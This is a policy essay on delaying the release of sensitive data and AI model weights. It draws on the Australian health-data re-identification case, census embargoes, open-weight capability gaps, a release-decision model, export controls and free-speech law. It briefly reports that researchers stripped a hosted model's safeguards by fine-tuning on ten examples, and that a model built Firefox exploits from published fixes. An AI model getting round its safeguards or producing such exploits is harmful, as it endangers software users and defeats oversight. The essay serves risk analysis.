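In August 2016 the Australian Department of Health published 30 years of medical and pharmacy bills for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people. It had encrypted the identity numbers of doctors and patients, removed some rare events and shifted dates by up to two weeks.

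In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) explain how they found two weaknesses. They read the department's description of its encryption, guessed the algorithm and reversed it, which exposed the doctors' numbers. They told the department in September, and it took the file down. By then, other people had been discussing the flaw on Twitter for weeks. The department could have avoided the flaw by giving each doctor a random number.

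The other weakness affected patients, and better encryption would not have fixed it. Teague searched the file for herself. It contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Adding the years in which two of her children were born left 59, and adding her state left 23. Adding the children's exact birthdays left nobody, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, a few ordinary facts would have been enough to find her. More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left over 9,000 of them unique, and would have spoiled many studies of pregnancy.

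The team then ran 43 searches using public information about athletes, politicians and others. Seven searches matched exactly one record, and the team thought three or four of those matches were probably right. That is plausible, since a 10% sample should contain about four of any 43 people.

Withdrawing the file stopped new downloads from the official site. But nobody had needed to register, according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), so the department had no list of people it could ask to delete their copies. Culnane and colleagues point out that a health insurer could match its customers' yearly payments to the file without anyone finding out.

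The government also tried to pass a retrospective law making it a crime to identify people in such files, but failed. The law would have discouraged researchers from looking for and reporting weaknesses, but would have done little to deter an insurer working in private.

### Start narrow, then widen

A publisher can widen access later but cannot narrow it, so it should start with a small group that is likely to find any problems. The Australian department could have published its method first and given the file only to approved researchers. Those researchers could have reported the encryption flaw while the department still knew who had copies. They might also have discovered that the patients' histories were too distinctive to publish at all.

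Suppose a file has a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden weakness, and approved researchers would find such a weakness within three months three times out of four. Publishing at once carries a 20% chance of exposing a weak file to everybody. Waiting three months cuts that chance to 5%, provided the office cancels publication if the researchers find a weakness, but everybody else gets the data three months later.

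OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, while it watched for misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. In August, before that release, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

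Recent delays have been much shorter. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, holding back the weights for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them freely.

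Two weeks is enough to find some weaknesses but rarely enough to repair hospital software across a country. A delay with a fixed end date also does little good if the developer intends to publish the weights regardless of what the testers find. Heron's developer could instead set conditions for each stage. For example, it could publish the weights only after hospitals had installed fixes for the flaws that Heron found.

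### Records that become safer with age

Statistical offices also use much longer delays. The United States opens individual census records after 72 years and the United Kingdom after 100. The 1921 records for England and Wales became public in January 2022, and the 1950 American records followed in April.

The delay works because facts about a person usually become less sensitive over time and many of the people die before the records are released. Teresa Rojas, who was 52 when she filled in her form, would be 124 when her income and illness became public under the American rule. A five-year-old in the same census would be 77, or 105 under the British rule, so the American rule exposes many more living people.

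Some facts stay sensitive longer than others. A family may still care about a hereditary illness long after a great-grandparent's wages have stopped mattering. When Britain opened most of its 1911 census early, in 2009, it withheld the column on infirmities until 2012.

### Whether weights age in the same way

Weights do not lose abilities with age. An old model becomes safer to publish only if better defences make its abilities less harmful, or if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In the second case, publishing it adds little risk, but the world may be no safer.

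| Danger | What would have to improve before release |
|---|---|
| Attacks on flaws in old software | Hospitals and other users install fixes or replace the software |
| Attacks based on newly published fixes | Fixes reach users much sooner |
| Help with making a known pathogen | Vaccines, treatments, disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders |

Old software is the most promising case. If defenders use Heron to find and repair flaws, the same model will find less to attack a few years later. But an old model can also attack new software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser, and built working attacks on six recent versions, at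 a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack. Mozilla will keep publishing fixes, so a model with this skill will keep finding new flaws to attack until fixes reach users very quickly.

Biological defences may take longer to improve than computer security. A company can update millions of computers in a day, but developing and delivering vaccines takes much longer.

A fixed waiting period like 72 years therefore makes little sense for weights. Heron's developer could instead retest Heron regularly against the software hospitals use. If Heron's score fell from 60 tasks to 3 because hospitals had fixed the flaws, the case for publishing would be much stronger. If hospitals had fixed the flaws only in the newest versions of their software and many still ran old versions, the test should include those too.

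### One census office and many AI developers

A statistical office usually holds the only complete copy of its census, and the law requires it to keep the answers confidential. If it delays release another ten years, researchers lose ten years of work on the data, but no competitor publishes the file in the meantime. AI developers have no such monopoly, because companies in several countries train similar models and governments can sponsor their own. No common legal duty applies to all of them.

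In July 2026, Britain's AISI estimated how long closed models keep their lead over open ones in hacking. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

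AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other measurements give broadly similar results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also matched the model's hacking ability to Opus 4.6. For GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap than the roughly four months suggested by Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview. The two comparisons used different tests, so both could be right.

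The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average gap in general ability since January 2026 is four months. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

These figures imply a limit to what one developer can achieve by waiting. Suppose publishing Heron would cause one extra successful attack a month, and somebody else will publish an equally capable model in five months. Withholding Heron would then prevent about five attacks. That could still be very worthwhile, especially if defenders use the time to repair software.

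But the argument that others will publish anyway can become self-fulfilling. If three developers each publish because they expect the other two to, they lose the five months they could have had by waiting. The gap exists partly because the developers of the strongest models have kept their weights private.

### Who gets delayed

Withholding a model also delays people who would have used it for defence. Commey modelled this trade-off mathematically, with three groups: sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who rely on whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations.

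When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal one, train one or use a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate λ of finding a substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. If the model would give a group an amount of useful ability q, then releasing it adds, on average, this much to what the group would otherwise have after t years:

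q × e^(−λt)

The formula multiplies the model's usefulness by the chance that the group has not yet found a substitute. With Commey's starting rates and equal usefulness for every group, the figures after one year are:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of q that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
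| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Assumed never to find one | 0% | 100% |

Defenders gain more from release here than sophisticated attackers do because defenders are slower to find substitutes. If defenders were faster than these attackers, the attackers would gain more. But opportunistic attackers gain the most, so the total harm depends on how many there are and what they can do.

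### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. In Commey's model, this gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the developer waits τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. Commey's starting figures assume that defenders take about five months on average.

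| Delay before public release | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Five months | 55% |
| One year | 70% |
| No public release | 72% |

Under these assumptions, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would seldom give defenders enough time. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, the same delay would be long enough 62% of the time. A developer could therefore achieve more by helping hospitals install fixes quickly than by waiting a few extra weeks.

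### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four release policies by scoring each on its benefits minus its harms over time, with later effects counting for less. Commey subtracts an extra penalty for open weights because nobody can recall them. The scores have no natural unit, and higher is better.

| Policy | Score with the starting figures | Share of 2,048 combinations in which it was best |
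|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The 2,048 combinations vary 13 of the model's assumptions. The share of combinations in which a release option does best is not the probability that it is the best option, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the trade-offs and did not estimate them from data. With a wider set of ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

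Commey's assumption that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse probably makes open release look better than it should for a model like Heron. That share would fall once somebody posted a copy without the safeguards.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a rival's open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day. If most of them get their substitutes this way, withholding a model delays both groups by roughly the same amount, and the argument that it mainly holds back defenders is much weaker. Attackers may still be faster at putting the new model to use.

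Developers can use the model to work out what they need to measure, such as how long hospitals take to protect themselves once they have access. The model cannot show that any particular release would do more good than harm, because nobody has good estimates for most of its inputs.

### The open-weight paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative may move risks to places where nobody can see them. Some users would turn to unofficial copies, and others to providers with weaker rules. Poorer countries would depend more on foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI. Organisations elsewhere can often run a small open model that they could never train.

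Gomes also points out that a ban on open weights would not solve the problem of fine-tuning. Researchers removed safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a host, unlike a publisher of weights, can inspect training requests or stop accepting them.

As evidence that people evade restrictions, Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case supports that claim, but it does not show that export controls increased the total risk, since smuggling is expensive and many buyers may have given up. Gomes's solution, chips that verify what software they run, would require new hardware and international agreement, and older chips would remain in use.

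### How defenders and attackers use the same release

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, takes a similar view in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

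Delangue is right that one good fix can protect many computers. But Papadatos's objection is strong where installing the fix is the slowest step, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can itself help attackers. Some capable weights are already public, so better defences are necessary in any case, but that is a poor reason to publish even more dangerous weights before the defences have improved.

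The balance may also differ between subjects. Many people can protect their own systems with a model that finds software flaws, but far fewer could protect anyone with instructions for making a pathogen. The case for controlling the second ability is therefore stronger.

### Export controls and China's draft

American export controls have limited power to stop the release of open weights because they generally exempt published software and technology. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

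Chip controls work earlier, by making future models harder to train. Commey notes that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A newer American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the rule slows those companies, closed developers' restraint may provide more time.

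China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or APIs. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would put other open-source exports through a simpler licensing process. The government might therefore be able to review a new model before its weights were released, but not restrict copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

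### American bills and free speech

Members of Congress have proposed stronger domestic rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. For open weights, approval is of little use after release. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had earlier considered and rejected a ban on open models.

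An American law could bind American developers and websites, but it could not prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights on a server in China. It could still make those weights harder to find and less attractive to American businesses.

Such a law would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. It reasoned that the government could restrict the program because of what it did, even though the code also expressed ideas.

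Nobody reads billions of weights as they would read source code, so it is easier to argue that a restriction concerns what the weights do. Developers could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them. A narrow law with clear tests for danger and quick access to a judge would probably have a better chance in court than a general ban.

Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information.
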